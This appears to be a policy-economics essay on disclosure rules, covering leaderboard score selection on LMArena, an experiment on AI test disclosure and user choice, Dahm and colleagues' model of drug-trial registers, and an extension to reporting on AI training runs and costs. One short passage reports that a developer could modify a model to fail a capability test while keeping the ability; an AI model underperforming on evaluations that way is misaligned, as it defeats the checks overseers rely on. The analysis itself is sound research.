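Suppose that all the variants are equally good and that their measured scores vary independently around the true value in a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Through luck alone, the best of two scores will be 0.56σ too high on average, the best of ten 1.54σ, and the best of fifty 2.25σ. Most of the gain comes from the first few attempts. The gain in points shrinks as more people vote, because σ shrinks.

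Singh and colleagues tried this on the real site by submitting two identical copies of Aya Vision 8B, a small Cohere model. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models ranked between them. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objected that the margins of error for the two identical copies overlapped, so the difference between their scores was only statistical noise. That is correct, but a developer that publishes the higher of two noisy scores still gains on average. If the margins, about 20 points in each direction, are 95% margins, the average gain from submitting two identical copies is about 6 points, roughly a third of the 17-point gap between these copies.

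The two sides disagree more sharply about how much testing many variants raises a developer's score. Singh and colleagues simulated the effect, but their paper gives inconsistent results, with a gain of about 100 points for ten variants in one passage and about 50 points for twenty in another. LMArena replied that the simulation was unrelated to real Arena data, because its result depended on how widely the simulated scores varied, which the researchers had chosen. LMArena estimated the real effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said it would shrink to zero as new votes came in. It argued that any larger gain must come from a better model, and that a good benchmark should help companies find their best model. It also denied favouring large companies, since any developer could test as many variants as the site had room for, and it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased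 models.

LMArena's criticism of the simulation is sound, and luck alone probably can't lift a model very far up the ranking. But its defence assumes that the model people can use is the one that earned the score, which was not true of Llama 4. Meta had entered a version customised to please human voters, and LMArena said Meta should have made this clearer (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). LMArena then added the publicly available version as a separate entry and published more than 2,000 of the contests so that people could judge for themselves.

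Singh and colleagues recommended that LMArena permanently publish every score, including those of private variants, and limit how many variants a company could test at once, to three, for example. But LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy*, updated in September 2025, still lets companies test several unreleased variants, see the results in private and withdraw a model. The leaderboard lists only publicly available models. If people voted on a model before its release, LMArena marks its score as preliminary until enough new votes have come in. The new votes should remove most of the luck from the published score, but outsiders still don't learn how the discarded variants did.

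Readers don't know how many variants a company tested, which makes it hard to correct a published score. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) instead asked how many variants a company could have tried before its lead over a rival stopped being good evidence that it had a better model. That number is higher when the variants get nearly all the same questions right and wrong, because trying more of them then adds few chances of a lucky score. In their examples, a company that picked the best of 27 related variants needed as large a lead as one that had made between 5 and 19 independent attempts.

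Yang and Chen also examined the Open LLM Leaderboard, which scores models on fixed sets of questions. They compared each model with the one ranked just below it, 394 pairs in all. In 391 pairs, the lead was too small to count as evidence that the higher-ranked model was better, even if the company had tested only one model. One of the other three leads no longer counted as evidence when they assumed three or more hidden variants. On this ranking, hidden selection therefore matters less than the small gaps between most neighbouring models.

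A register of training runs might not reveal this kind of selection. Developers can make many variants from one large training run by changing the shorter training that follows it, and a register based on a compute threshold might list them all as a single entry. A results database would need to include every score on a given test, even those of variants the developer never released, to show outsiders what the developer discarded.

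### What partial disclosure does for users

Publishing only capability results is a form of partial disclosure. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) reports an online experiment with 330 participants that tested whether partial disclosure helps people who are choosing between AI systems.

Each participant made 30 decisions, ten in each of three tasks: judging whether a picture of skin showed cancer, whether to approve a loan, and whether a hotel review was genuine. They could make each decision themselves or hand it to one of ten simulated AI systems. The good systems were right 90% of the time and the bad ones 15%. Participants earned 30 coins, worth about ten US cents, for each correct answer. After each decision, they learned whether the answer was right and were shown ten new systems, so they couldn't find one good system and keep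 using it.

The researchers varied the number of bad systems (three, six or nine out of ten) and how much participants could learn about them. One group saw only the systems' names. Another also saw each system's test accuracy, which was enough to rule out most of the bad systems. The remaining third scored well in tests but failed in use because they had learned from poor data. A final group also saw the quality of the data and could identify every good system. The researchers tested full disclosure only where nine of the ten systems were bad.

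With six bad systems out of ten, someone choosing at random had a 40% chance of picking a good one. Choosing only among those with high test accuracy raised the chance to 67%, because four of the remaining six were good. With nine bad systems, the same method raised it only from 10% to 25%.

The results broadly followed this pattern. With three bad systems, average earnings rose by 36 coins per task, or about 1.2 more correct answers out of ten, when test accuracy was shown. With six, the gain was 24 coins. With nine, it was 8 coins, too small to distinguish from chance, whereas full disclosure increased earnings by 91 coins, or about three more correct answers.

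With partial disclosure, people handed over about as many decisions to AI as before but chose better systems. Even under full disclosure, participants handed over only 58% of their decisions, although they could see which system was 90% accurate. Erlei and colleagues calculate that not handing over every decision cost participants an average of 147 coins over the whole experiment. The researchers suggest overconfidence, a wish to stay in control and lingering distrust of AI as possible reasons.

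The accuracy figures helped partly because participants saw one for every system and could trust it. A real buyer may see a score only when the developer liked the result, and that score may be the best of many attempts. The experiment supports the case that disclosure helps users choose, but because it kept the supply of AI systems and their prices fixed, it can't show whether developers would build fewer systems if they had to publish every result.

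## Why a compulsory register can reduce the number of trials

A drug company deciding whether to run a trial compares its expected earnings with and without it. Disclosure rules affect both amounts because they change what doctors conclude from a published result and from the absence of one. Dahm and colleagues analyzed this decision for a company that has one drug and can run one trial on it. They were thinking mainly of drugs already on sale, because the scandals over selective reporting had involved such drugs. The reasoning also applies to trials for a new drug's approval, as long as better evidence means higher profit.

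### The company's decision

In the model, the drug is either good (it works as well as the competing treatment) or bad (it works less well). Nobody, including the company, knows which. Everyone initially believes that the drug is good with probability q, which is called its perceived quality.

The company can pay K for a trial, which reveals the truth with probability x and is otherwise inconclusive. In the model, the company can hide a result but can't forge one, though Dahm and colleagues acknowledge that companies sometimes make a trial look better than it was. Doctors, insurers and others who decide about the drug, whom the model treats as a single reader, then revise their opinion of it. The company's profit, Π, rises with the drug's perceived quality, and the paper cites evidence for this assumption from the market for ulcer drugs.

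Suppose, for example, that profit in millions of dollars is 100 times the square of perceived quality, or Π = 100q². The drug starts at q = 0.5, so the company earns $25 million if nothing changes readers' minds. It earns $100 million if they become certain that the drug is good and nothing if they become certain that it is bad. The trial has an 80% chance of being conclusive (x = 0.8). Amounts of this size are realistic, since Dahm and colleagues quote an estimate that a single trial can cost from $1 million to more than $50 million.

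Suppose 100 companies in this position each run their trial. Fifty of the drugs are good and fifty are bad. The trials prove 40 of the good drugs good and 40 of the bad ones bad. The other 20 trials, 10 of good drugs and 10 of bad ones, are inconclusive.

### With no disclosure rule

If no rule requires disclosure, a company publishes a good result and hides a bad one. An inconclusive result gives it nothing to show. When a company publishes nothing, readers therefore can't tell whether the result was bad or inconclusive, or whether there was a trial at all.

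What they make of silence depends on whether they think the company ran a trial. Suppose they do. Of the 100 companies, 40 publish a good result and 60 stay silent, and only 10 of the silent ones have a good drug. Readers who understand this lower their estimate from one in two to one in six. In general, perceived quality after silence is

q′ = q(1 − x) / (1 − xq).

The top of the fraction is the probability that the drug is good but the trial was inconclusive, and the bottom is the probability that the company has no good result to publish.

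A perceived quality of one in six brings a profit of only 2.8. A company that runs the trial therefore has a 40% chance of earning 100 and a 60% chance of earning 2.8, which averages 41.7 before the cost of the trial. A company that skips the trial is silent too, and readers who expected a trial treat it like any other silent company, so it earns 2.8. Running the trial pays as long as it costs no more than the difference, 38.9:

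K ≤ xq[Π(1) − Π(q′)].

Now suppose that readers expect no trial. Silence then tells them nothing, and perceived quality stays at 0.5. A company that surprises them by running a trial has a 40% chance of earning 100 and otherwise still earns 25, an average of 55. Without the trial it earns 25. The company will therefore do as readers expect, and skip the trial, only if the cost is at least 30:

K ≥ xq[Π(1) − Π(q)].

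Economists call this an equilibrium, because the company does best by doing what readers expect and readers are right to expect it. If the trial costs less than 30, the only equilibrium is for the company to run it. If it costs more than 38.9, the company never runs it. Between the two figures, whether the company runs the trial depends on what readers expect.

Those expectations can lead a company to run a trial that leaves it worse off. If the trial costs 35 and readers expect it, the company runs it and keeps an average of 6.7. It would keep 25 if it could convince readers that it had never run a trial. But a company hiding a bad result would also claim to have run no trial, so readers have no reason to believe the claim.

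### A compulsory register on its own

Suppose a law now requires companies to enter each trial in a public register before it starts, and forbids them to publish results from unregistered trials. The law doesn't require them to publish any results.

The register lets a company prove that it ran no trial. If the company has no entry, readers can conclude that it ran none, because a secret trial would be useless to it when even a good result would have to stay secret. The company's silence therefore doesn't lower perceived quality, which stays at 0.5, and the company earns 25.

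For a company that does run the trial, nothing has changed. Readers see the entry, and if no good result follows they lower their estimate to one in six, exactly as they did when they merely expected a trial. The average profit before costs is still 41.7. But the company now compares this with 25 instead of 2.8, so it runs the trial only if the cost is at most 16.7:

K ≤ xqΠ(1) + (1 − xq)Π(q′) − Π(q).

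The deterrence effect is that the register stops some trials from going ahead. In the example, a company that would certainly run a trial costing 20 with no rule would certainly not run it with the register. The register does not prevent selective reporting, since companies can still hide bad results. Readers who already expected a trial learn no more from it than they would without the register, so for them the register's only effect is fewer trials.

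A voluntary register would have no effect in this model. Suppose readers believed that companies ran only the trials they registered. A company could then run an unregistered trial, publish the result if it was good, and otherwise look like a company that had run no trial. Before costs, it would earn 55 on average, compared with 41.7 if it registered. So no company would register, and readers would stop relying on the register. Dahm and colleagues use this to explain why the voluntary registers of the time had not ended selective reporting.

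### A register with a voluntary results database

If there is also a results database, a company can choose to post the full result of a registered trial, but anything it posts must be accurate.

A company with a good result posts it. The more important change is that a company with an inconclusive result can now prove that its trial failed to give an answer. It does so because posting keeps its perceived quality at 0.5, whereas silence would lower it to one in six. Only companies with bad results then stay silent, and readers who work this out correctly assume that any registered trial without a posted result had a bad one. Bad results therefore become known although no law requires anyone to publish them. Dahm and colleagues call this full transparency, because readers know which trials took place and what each one found.

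A company that runs the trial now has a 40% chance of earning 100, a 20% chance of earning 25 and a 40% chance of earning nothing. The average is 45. The register still lets a company without a trial earn 25, so the highest acceptable cost is 20:

K ≤ xqΠ(1) + x(1 − q)Π(0) + (1 − x)Π(q) − Π(q).

Companies will pay more for a trial when the database exposes their bad results, because the companies it helps gain more in total than the others lose. With the register alone, readers are suspicious of all 60 silent companies. The database frees the 20 with inconclusive results from that suspicion, and each of them earns 22.2 more. Each of the other 40 loses the 2.8 it had left.

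All this depends on entries detailed enough for readers to tell an inconclusive result from a bad one. Dahm and colleagues doubted that real databases would always meet this standard. At the time, if a company had already posted a trial's results, leading medical journals would accept the trial only if the posting was shorter than 500 words. If readers can't tell the two kinds of result apart, the database is just another place to report selectively, and the cost limit falls back to 16.7.

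### A voluntary database on its own

The last rule keeps the database but drops the register, so readers can no longer see whether a trial took place. If they expect one and are as sceptical as before, they will treat a missing result as a bad one.

A company that runs the trial posts anything except a bad result and earns 45 on average, as it did with the register in place. But a company that skips the trial can't prove it. It looks exactly like a company that is hiding a bad result, so readers are sure that its drug is bad and it earns nothing. The company will therefore pay up to the full 45 for the trial:

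K ≤ xqΠ(1) + x(1 − q)Π(0) + (1 − x)Π(q) − Π(0).

Of the four arrangements, this one leads companies to run the most expensive trials, and readers learn every result. Dahm and colleagues conclude that it is the best policy if readers are well enough informed to be sceptical. However, the equilibrium without a trial is still possible. If readers expect no trial, they again learn nothing from silence, and a company can safely skip any trial that costs 30 or more. When a trial costs between 30 and 45, the policy therefore works only if readers already expect companies to run it.

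The table sets out the comparison that the company makes in each case, in millions of dollars.

| Rule | Average profit with the trial, before its cost | Profit without the trial | Highest cost at which the trial pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule, readers expect a trial | 41.7 | 2.8 | 38.9 |
| No rule, readers expect no trial | 55 | 25 | 30 |
| Compulsory register | 41.7 | 25 | 16.7 |
| Compulsory register with voluntary database | 45 | 25 | 20 |
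| Voluntary database, readers expect a trial | 45 | 0 | 45 |

When readers expect a trial, the profit from running one hardly depends on the disclosure rule. It is lowest when companies can hide bad results, because sceptical readers take that possibility into account. The profit without a trial varies much more, from 0 to 25. A register therefore deters trials mainly by raising the profit a company can make without one.

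Some companies would therefore welcome a register. If the trial costs 25 and no rule applies, the company runs it and keeps 16.7. With a register, the company skips the trial and keeps 25, while readers lose whatever they would have learned from it.

### Why the shape of profit matters

The result depends on increasing returns to reputation. The example assumed that profit rises with the square of perceived quality, so each further gain in perceived quality is worth more than the last. If profit instead rises in a straight line, Π = 100q, the company earns 50 when perceived quality is 0.5. Registering a trial gives it a 40% chance of earning 100 and a 60% chance of earning 16.7, which also averages 50. The trial adds nothing to expected profit, so the company won't run it if it costs anything. With the database, the chances become 40% of earning 100, 20% of earning 50 and 40% of earning nothing,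 and the average is still 50.

With a register, a trial is a fair bet on perceived quality. Readers judge correctly on average, so the possible rise and the possible fall balance out. If profit rises in a straight line with perceived quality, the trial has no value to the company. It has value only if the company gains more from a rise than it loses from a fall. With Π = 100q², the possible rise adds 30 to average profit and the possible fall subtracts 13.3, so the company is willing to pay up to 16.7 for the trial.

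If profit rises with perceived quality at a decreasing rate, the company would avoid even a trial that cost nothing. For instance, if profit is 100 times the square root of perceived quality, someone would have to pay the company 6.2 to run the trial under the register alone, and 16.6 if there were also a database.

Without a register, the straight line discourages trials much less. If no rule applies, the company still runs any trial that costs less than 20, and it may run one that costs up to 33.3. With the voluntary database alone, the limit is 50. In these cases the company runs trials partly to avoid suspicion, which reduces profit whatever the shape of the curve.

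Dahm and colleagues believe that drug companies enjoy increasing returns. They cite a study of new drugs in which the most successful tenth accounted for 52% of the total value. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the model depends on how one drug's profit responds to a change in its own reputation. Even if profit rose in a straight line with reputation, a few drugs could earn most of the money by being far better than the rest.

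*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) offers a better argument. It studies firms that can pay to find out how harmful their products are. A firm with good news can sell more units and charge more for each. If the demand curve is a straight line, profit is proportional to the square of the gap between the highest price anyone would pay and the sum of the product's cost and expected harm, which gives the same kind of curve as Π = 100q². The argument assumes the firm can change its price. If an insurer or government has fixed the price, good news brings only extra sales, and with the same demand curve profit becomes a straight line. The model therefore implies that registers are more likely to stop trials in markets where prices can't respond to the results.

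### Readers who are not sceptical

The argument so far assumes that readers know enough to draw the right conclusion from a company's silence. They need to know how good the drug seemed beforehand, how likely the trial was to be conclusive, and how much the company stood to gain. Dahm and colleagues think this assumption may be reasonable for a committee that searches all the evidence before an insurer decides whether to cover a drug. A busy doctor who reads the occasional article is less likely to wonder about unpublished trials.

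They therefore also consider a reader who thinks about a trial only if there is some sign that it took place. This reader believes a good result if one appears. If a register shows that there was a trial, the reader reasons as before. If there is no register and no result appears, the reader's opinion of the drug stays at 0.5.

Selective reporting now increases the company's earnings. With no rule, the company earns 55 on average if it runs the trial and 25 if it doesn't, so it runs the trial if the cost is below 30. There is only one equilibrium, because the reader has no expectations that could affect the outcome. With sceptical readers, the company would have earned an average of 41.7 from running the trial. The extra 13.3 comes from readers who overestimate a drug whose trial was inconclusive or bad.

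The voluntary database no longer has any effect, so the limit is 30, the same as without it. Silence does not hurt a company, whether it ran no trial or has an inconclusive result, so it has no reason to post such a result. The two rules that include a register still give limits of 16.7 and 20, because an entry in the register alerts even this reader.

The policy that was best for sceptical readers is therefore useless when readers are not sceptical, which leaves a choice between no rule and a register with a database. If a trial costs less than 20, it goes ahead under either policy, and the register and database make its bad results public as well as its good ones. If it costs between 20 and 30, it goes ahead only if there is no rule. Which policy is better depends on how many trials fall into each range and how much their results are worth. Dahm and colleagues give the register and database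 only qualified support.

### Other theories of compulsory disclosure

The idea of the sceptical reader goes back to Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981), in which buyers expect any product information that a salesman withholds to be unfavourable. Sanford Grossman published a similar result the same year. Dye writes in *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* that their conclusion was surprising at the time because it meant a market could work well even when sellers knew more than buyers.

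Suppose ten sellers each know the quality of their own product and all stay silent. Buyers assume that each product is average. The seller with the best product gains by revealing its quality, and buyers then assume a lower average for the other nine. The second-best seller now gains by doing the same, and so on until only the worst is left. Economists call this unravelling. If it runs to the end, a law that compels sellers to reveal what they know changes nothing.

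Unravelling requires buyers to be sure that the seller has something to reveal. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, buyers can't be sure, because testing costs some firms more than others and buyers don't know which firms have tested. A firm with bad news can therefore hide among firms that never tested. Buyers suspect all silent firms to some degree, but not enough to make those with bad news disclose it. Compulsory disclosure leads firms to test less, because they can no longer hide bad news if they test and buyers no longer suspect untested firms of hiding it.

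Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either compulsory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society. Compulsory disclosure helps buyers judge the products that firms have tested, and it spares untested products from undeserved suspicion. Voluntary disclosure leads more firms to test, so more favorable results reach buyers. Polinsky and Shavell could not find a simple condition for when each rule is better.

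*Quality Testing and Disclosure* (Matthews and Postlewaite, 1985) presents a sharper version of the paradox, in which a seller will fail to test and disclose only if disclosure is compulsory. The model of Dahm and colleagues comes close to this when profit rises linearly. A company that would run a cheap trial under a voluntary database won't run it if a compulsory register would show that no trial took place. Matthews and Postlewaite also showed that, in some circumstances, both buyers and sellers would prefer buyers not to know a product's quality when they purchase it, whereas Dahm and colleagues assume that less uncertainty is always better.

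*Strategic Disclosure of Research Results* (Henry, 2009) presents the model most similar to the drug-trial model. A researcher with an interest in the outcome can carry out a series of studies and choose which to report. If outsiders can't see how much research was done, the researcher has to do more of it to convince them, and in equilibrium reports everything. This makes the researcher worse off than if the research effort were visible, just as the drug company loses money on a trial that readers expect. Henry concludes that the extra research can benefit society, so a law compelling disclosure can do harm. He also identifies cases in which the researcher withholds results, which make compulsory disclosure more attractive.

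Shavell (1994) disagrees most clearly, finding in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* that compulsory disclosure is desirable for sellers. In his model, voluntary disclosure gives people too strong an incentive to acquire information. He saw a case for allowing silence only for buyers. A mining company, for instance, might never survey a piece of land if it had to tell the owner about any ore before buying the land.

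Much of this disagreement comes from how the models treat the cost of a trial. Dahm and colleagues rank policies by how much readers learn, without subtracting what companies spend on trials. By that standard the voluntary database does best in the example, because companies will pay up to 45 for a trial. But 25 of that 45 is what they would pay to avoid undeserved suspicion. A register removes the suspicion, so the same trial is worth only 20 to the company. If the trial costs 40 and its results are worth 30 to society, the voluntary database can lead the company to run it at a net loss of 10, whereas with a register the company would not run it.

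A company can also be willing to pay too little for testing. In Polinsky and Shavell's model with straight-line demand, the information is worth twice as much to society as to the firm under compulsory disclosure, because buyers keep part of the benefit. This comparison assumes that the product sells at cost, and in other markets the firm's gain can exceed society's. Where the firm's gain is too small, pressure from suspicious buyers may bring the amount of testing closer to what society needs. Shavell's later work with Polinsky is therefore less favourable to compulsory disclosure than his 1994 article.

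His 1994 result also depends on what sellers know at the start. In *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*, Bar-Gill and Porat (2017) accept that compulsory disclosure leads to the best outcome if seller and buyer are equally well informed before the seller investigates, but show that this no longer holds if the seller already knows more about the asset than the buyer. In the published version, they conclude that voluntary disclosure is then more efficient under certain conditions. A drug company may well have private hints from earlier laboratory work, but the model of Dahm and colleagues assumes that it has none.

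These models also differ in what the law compels. In Dahm and colleagues' model, companies must announce a trial, and sceptical readers assume that any unpublished results are unfavourable. Polinsky and Shavell's model requires companies to disclose their findings and assumes that the state can discover whether a company has tested. They justify this assumption by the state's power to demand documents and testimony under oath, which a private auditor lacks. In both models, companies test less because outsiders can believe a company that says it has no results. A law that compelled publication but gave nobody the means to check for hidden trials would not have the same effect. In *The Enforcement of Mandatory Disclosure Rules*, Dahm, González and Porteiro (2018) found that even where the state can check, stricter enforcement reduces selective reporting but also discourages companies from looking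 for information.

Polinsky and Shavell point out that compulsory and voluntary disclosure lead to the same amount of testing if a firm has to compensate buyers for all harm, whether or not it was careless. Buyers then don't need to know how risky the product is. If the firm is liable only when it was careless, it takes enough care to avoid paying, and the earlier results apply again.

All the calculations for the drug company used a fixed trial with an 80% chance of an answer. In reality the company designs the trial, and Dahm and colleagues suggest that a register could affect the design too. DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019), in *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, studied sellers who choose their own test. They found that simple pass-or-fail certificates are likely to dominate such markets, and that a regulator could improve matters by raising the standard for a pass. The number of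 trials could therefore stay the same while the trials became less informative.

Real companies also disclose more bad news than the drug company in the model. In *Random Disclosure Costs*, Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026) found that a substantial number of the earnings forecasts managers choose to publish were worse than investors had expected. They attribute this to costs and benefits of disclosure that vary between firms and that outsiders can't observe, such as the risk of a lawsuit or of helping a competitor. If some drug companies also have private reasons to publish bad results, a rule requiring them to do so changes less for them, and their silence is harder for readers to interpret.

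## When the same deterrence applies to AI training runs

A drug trial earns a company money only through what it reveals about the drug. A training run also produces a model that the developer can sell or use, so the developer may go ahead even if publishing the test results is likely to hurt it. Whether disclosure reduces the number of runs therefore depends on how profitable the runs are apart from their test results.

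### A run that also makes a product

The drug-trial model of Dahm and colleagues has no product in it, but one extra term is enough to add one. This extension is not in their paper. Let R be the AI model's commercial value apart from what test results do to its reputation, I the expected gain from those results, and C the cost of training and testing. The developer trains if

R + I ≥ C.

For a drug trial R is zero, so the trial goes ahead only if the gain from its results covers its cost.

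Disclosure rules change I. Suppose customers are not sceptical, so they think no worse of an AI model when its developer publishes no results. With no rule, the developer publishes good results and hides bad ones. Under full transparency the bad results come out too, and I falls by

x(1 − q)[Π(q) − Π(0)].

As before, q is the AI model's perceived quality, x is the chance that testing gives a clear answer, and Π is the part of profit that depends on perceived quality. The probability of a clear bad result is x(1 − q), and the bracket is the profit the developer loses when customers learn of that result. Their product is the average cost of no longer being able to hide bad news. The rule stops a run only if the run's surplus without the rule, R + I − C, was smaller than this cost.

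The figures in this example are invented and in millions of dollars. Reputation works as it did for the drug company (Π = 100q², q = 0.5, x = 0.8), so I is 30 with no rule and 20 under full transparency. Training and testing together cost 500. The developer therefore trains if it expects the AI model to be worth at least 470 commercially with no rule, or at least 480 under full transparency. Under full transparency, a developer that expects 475 drops the run, while one that expects 600 still trains but is 10 worse off on average than with no rule.

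The same loss of 10 stops a much larger share of drug trials than of training runs. A trial with no product can't have a surplus above 30, because its results are worth at most 30 to the company. If trial costs are spread evenly between 0 and 30, transparency stops a third of the trials. If the surpluses of training runs are spread evenly between 0 and 1,000, transparency stops one run in a hundred.

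The extension also changes the result when reputation has diminishing returns. A drug company in that case avoids even a free trial, but an AI developer with the square-root profits used earlier still trains if the AI model's commercial value exceeds the cost by at least 16.6.

The effect could still be large when the product is valuable, because a bad safety result could damage everything the company sells. If there is a one in ten chance of a result that would cost the company $5 billion once public, disclosure lowers the expected value of the run by $500 million. That could stop a run that would otherwise make a good profit.

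Disclosure rules are also more likely to deter training runs with little commercial value of their own. When a developer gives an AI model away to attract customers, investors or staff, most of the return comes through reputation. Such a run is more like a drug trial than a run for a paid product is, and a rule that exposes bad results removes more of the developer's reason to do it.

### Differences besides the product

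Anyone who can use an AI model knows that somebody trained it, whereas a drug company can run a trial without outsiders knowing. Customers would therefore learn little from a register of training runs about models that have been released. This matters if customers are sceptical and assume that the developer tested whatever it released.

Suppose a developer's customers think this way, but nobody would suspect it of hiding an abandoned run if it trained nothing. With the drug company's figures, the developer gains an average of 16.7 from training if it publishes only good results. A rule that makes every result public raises the gain to 20, as adding a results database to the register did for the drug company, making training slightly more attractive.

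The effect reverses if customers suspect hidden runs. A developer that trains nothing then looks like one that has hidden a failure, so the gain from training is 38.9 with no rule. A register removes this suspicion, and the gain falls to 20 when all results are public. When customers are sceptical, deterrence therefore depends on how much they worry about runs that never led to a release.

A register of training runs also doesn't show whether the developer tested the AI model. A medical trial is itself a test, so a trial register records the testing. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, by Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, suggests borrowing from trial registration and having developers register the tests they carry out before release, along with the test data, measures and procedure. For evaluations, that would be closer to a trial register than a list of training runs is.

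Another difference is that a drug stays the same after a bad trial, whereas a developer can retrain an AI model and test it again. Test results are therefore useful to the developer even if nobody else sees them, and a disclosure rule doesn't remove this benefit. When a test costs 25 and its published results bring in only 20, the developer will still run it if finding a fault early saves more than 5.

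AI test results are also easier to influence than the trial results in the theoretical model, which a company can hide but not forge. Guha and colleagues point out that developers train the most advanced models on so much of the web that a high score may overstate what a model can do. They add that a developer that wants to stay below a capability threshold could modify a model to fail the test while keeping the ability. A developer that can influence its published scores has less to fear from publication, so the rule deters fewer runs, but the published results are also less useful to readers.

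The drug-trial model by Dahm and colleagues predicts that transparency deters trials of drugs that people already feel fairly sure about, whether they think well or badly of them. With the figures used here and a test that costs 15, developers under no rule test if perceived quality is between about 0.2 and 0.89. Under full transparency they test only if it is between 0.25 and 0.75, so most of the lost tests are of products with a good reputation.

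Dahm and colleagues consider this the less harmful kind of loss, because a trial of a well-understood drug teaches people less. They add that companies would also run fewer "seeding trials", which are mainly meant to influence what doctors prescribe. Some capability benchmarks may serve a similar purpose when a developer already knows that its model will score well. But a perceived quality of 0.8 still leaves a one in five chance that the product is bad, which may be a lot of uncertainty when a dangerous ability is involved.

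### Lost runs, lost evaluations and lost releases

So far the costs of training and testing have been a single sum. In practice a developer can pay for one without the other, and it decides whether to release the model after making both choices. Suppose that training costs 475 of the 500 in the example and testing costs 25, and that customers are again not sceptical.

With no rule, the developer tests because the results bring in 30 on average. If it must publish every test result but may choose not to test, the results bring in only 20, and it saves 5 by skipping the tests. It then trains if the AI model is worth at least 475. If testing is also compulsory, the developer can avoid the tests only by not training, so it trains only if the model is worth at least 480.

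The table shows what three developers would do. They differ only in how much they expect to earn from the model itself.

| Rule | Model worth 472 | Model worth 478 | Model worth 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | Trains and tests | Trains and tests | Trains and tests |
| All results public, testing optional | Doesn't train | Trains, doesn't test | Trains, doesn't test |
| All results public, testing compulsory | Doesn't train | Doesn't train | Trains, tests and publishes |
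| Notification and results go only to an authority | Trains and tests | Trains and tests | Trains and tests |

When testing is optional, the main loss is in evaluations. Even a developer with a very profitable model stops testing, because the model's sales don't depend on the test. Customers still get the model, but they know less about it than they would without a disclosure rule, when they would at least see the good results. Counting training runs would miss almost all of this loss.

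Compulsory testing preserves the evaluations but deters a few more training runs. In the table, it deters two runs instead of one, and customers learn everything about the third model. If tests cost less than 20, optional and compulsory testing have the same effect, since developers would choose to test anyway. Cheaper tests therefore reduce deterrence as well as expense.

Confidential notification doesn't affect any of the three developers, because customers can't react to a report they never see. This assumes the report costs almost nothing. The developer with a model worth 472 has a surplus of only 2, so a report costing 3 would deter it from training the model even if only the authority read the report.

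A duty to publish results only upon release affects a later decision. By then the developer has paid for training, so that cost no longer matters. Suppose the tests have gone badly and the developer has a choice between releasing the AI model with its results and keeping it for internal use. Let U be what internal use is worth. The developer releases the model only if

R − U ≥ Π(q) − Π(0),

which is 25 in the example. If the model is worth 2,000 on the market and 1,000 inside the company, the developer releases it and accepts the damage to its reputation. If it is worth 1,990 inside the company, the developer keeps it there. The number of runs is the same in both cases, but in the second customers lose the product and its test results.

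A developer is also less reluctant to begin training when it can use the model internally, because if the tests go badly, it can still recover part of its investment without publishing the results.

### What large runs cost and how many there are

The size of the effect depends partly on how a possible loss of reputation compares with the money at stake in a run. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate what a run costs by dividing the number of operations by the speed a chip actually achieves, which gives the chip-hours, and multiplying these by the rental price. For the main stage of training, they assume that chips work at 15% to 35% of their maximum speed and cost $1.50 to $3 an hour.

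With these assumptions, a run of 10^25 operations costs roughly $12 million to $56 million, and a run of 10^26 costs $120 million to $560 million. The European Commission's example of 370,000 chip-hours implies more efficient use of the chips, at about half their maximum speed, which would put a run of 10^25 at $9 million to $17 million. These figures cover only chip time for the run itself, on a type of chip that newer chips have overtaken.

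The largest runs need far more money up front because someone has to build the data centre. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects that the hardware for the largest run will cost about $200 billion by 2030 if past trends continue. Its estimates range from $30 billion in the cautious scenario to $1 trillion in the most aggressive one. A developer can use the same hardware for many runs and for serving customers, so these sums overstate the cost of a single run.

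Denain and Wu found that MiniMax and Z.ai, like OpenAI, spend most of their development budgets on something other than final runs. Both are much smaller Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they went public. Final runs took 22.6% of spending on research and development computing at MiniMax (about $32 million) and 12.3% at Z.ai (about $27 million), compared with about a tenth at OpenAI. The MiniMax figure is uncertain because it depends heavily on a guess about one video model. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do, so they probably account for a smaller share of computing operations than of spending.

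Because of this division of spending, disclosure is much more likely to stop a project at the planning stage than to stop a final run that is ready to start. By the time a company starts its final run, it has already paid for the experiments, so it compares the AI model's value with only the remaining cost. Suppose a project costs $5 billion in total, including $500 million for the final run, and the resulting model is worth $5 billion. At the outset the project only breaks even, so any expected loss from disclosure could stop it. Just before the final run, the company stands to gain $4.5 billion by going ahead.

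Experimental runs resemble drug trials more than final runs do, because a company does them mainly for information. But the company uses that information to design its next model, so the experiment is valuable to it whether or not customers trust the results.

The number of runs above the thresholds is still modest but growing fast. Epoch AI's list, which stops in mid-2025, contains 33 publicly known models trained with at least 10^25 operations, and Epoch estimates that two of them exceeded 10^26. Another 22 were probably below 10^25, but Epoch could not rule out that they were above it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecast a median of 165 released models above 10^25 by the end of 2028 (range 103 to 306) and 81 above 10^26 (range 45 to 148).

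Epoch AI's own projection, published a month later, puts the number of notable models above 10^26 at about 30 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The 2027 figure could range from 10 to 80, depending on investment and how many companies keep up with the leaders. Like the list, the projection leaves out models that developers never reveal, and it counts several versions built on the same run as one.

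If only 1% of runs had a surplus small enough for disclosure to matter, a disclosure rule would stop about one of the 81 models in the median forecast. If 10% did, it would stop about eight. Developers don't publish the profit they expect from each run, so it is hard to say which figure is closer to the truth.

### Who bears the cost of reporting

Reporting also costs money. If F is the cost of complying, the developer trains when R + I ≥ C + F. Unlike the damage to reputation, F arises even if the authority keeps every report secret, and it applies to good AI models as much as to bad ones.

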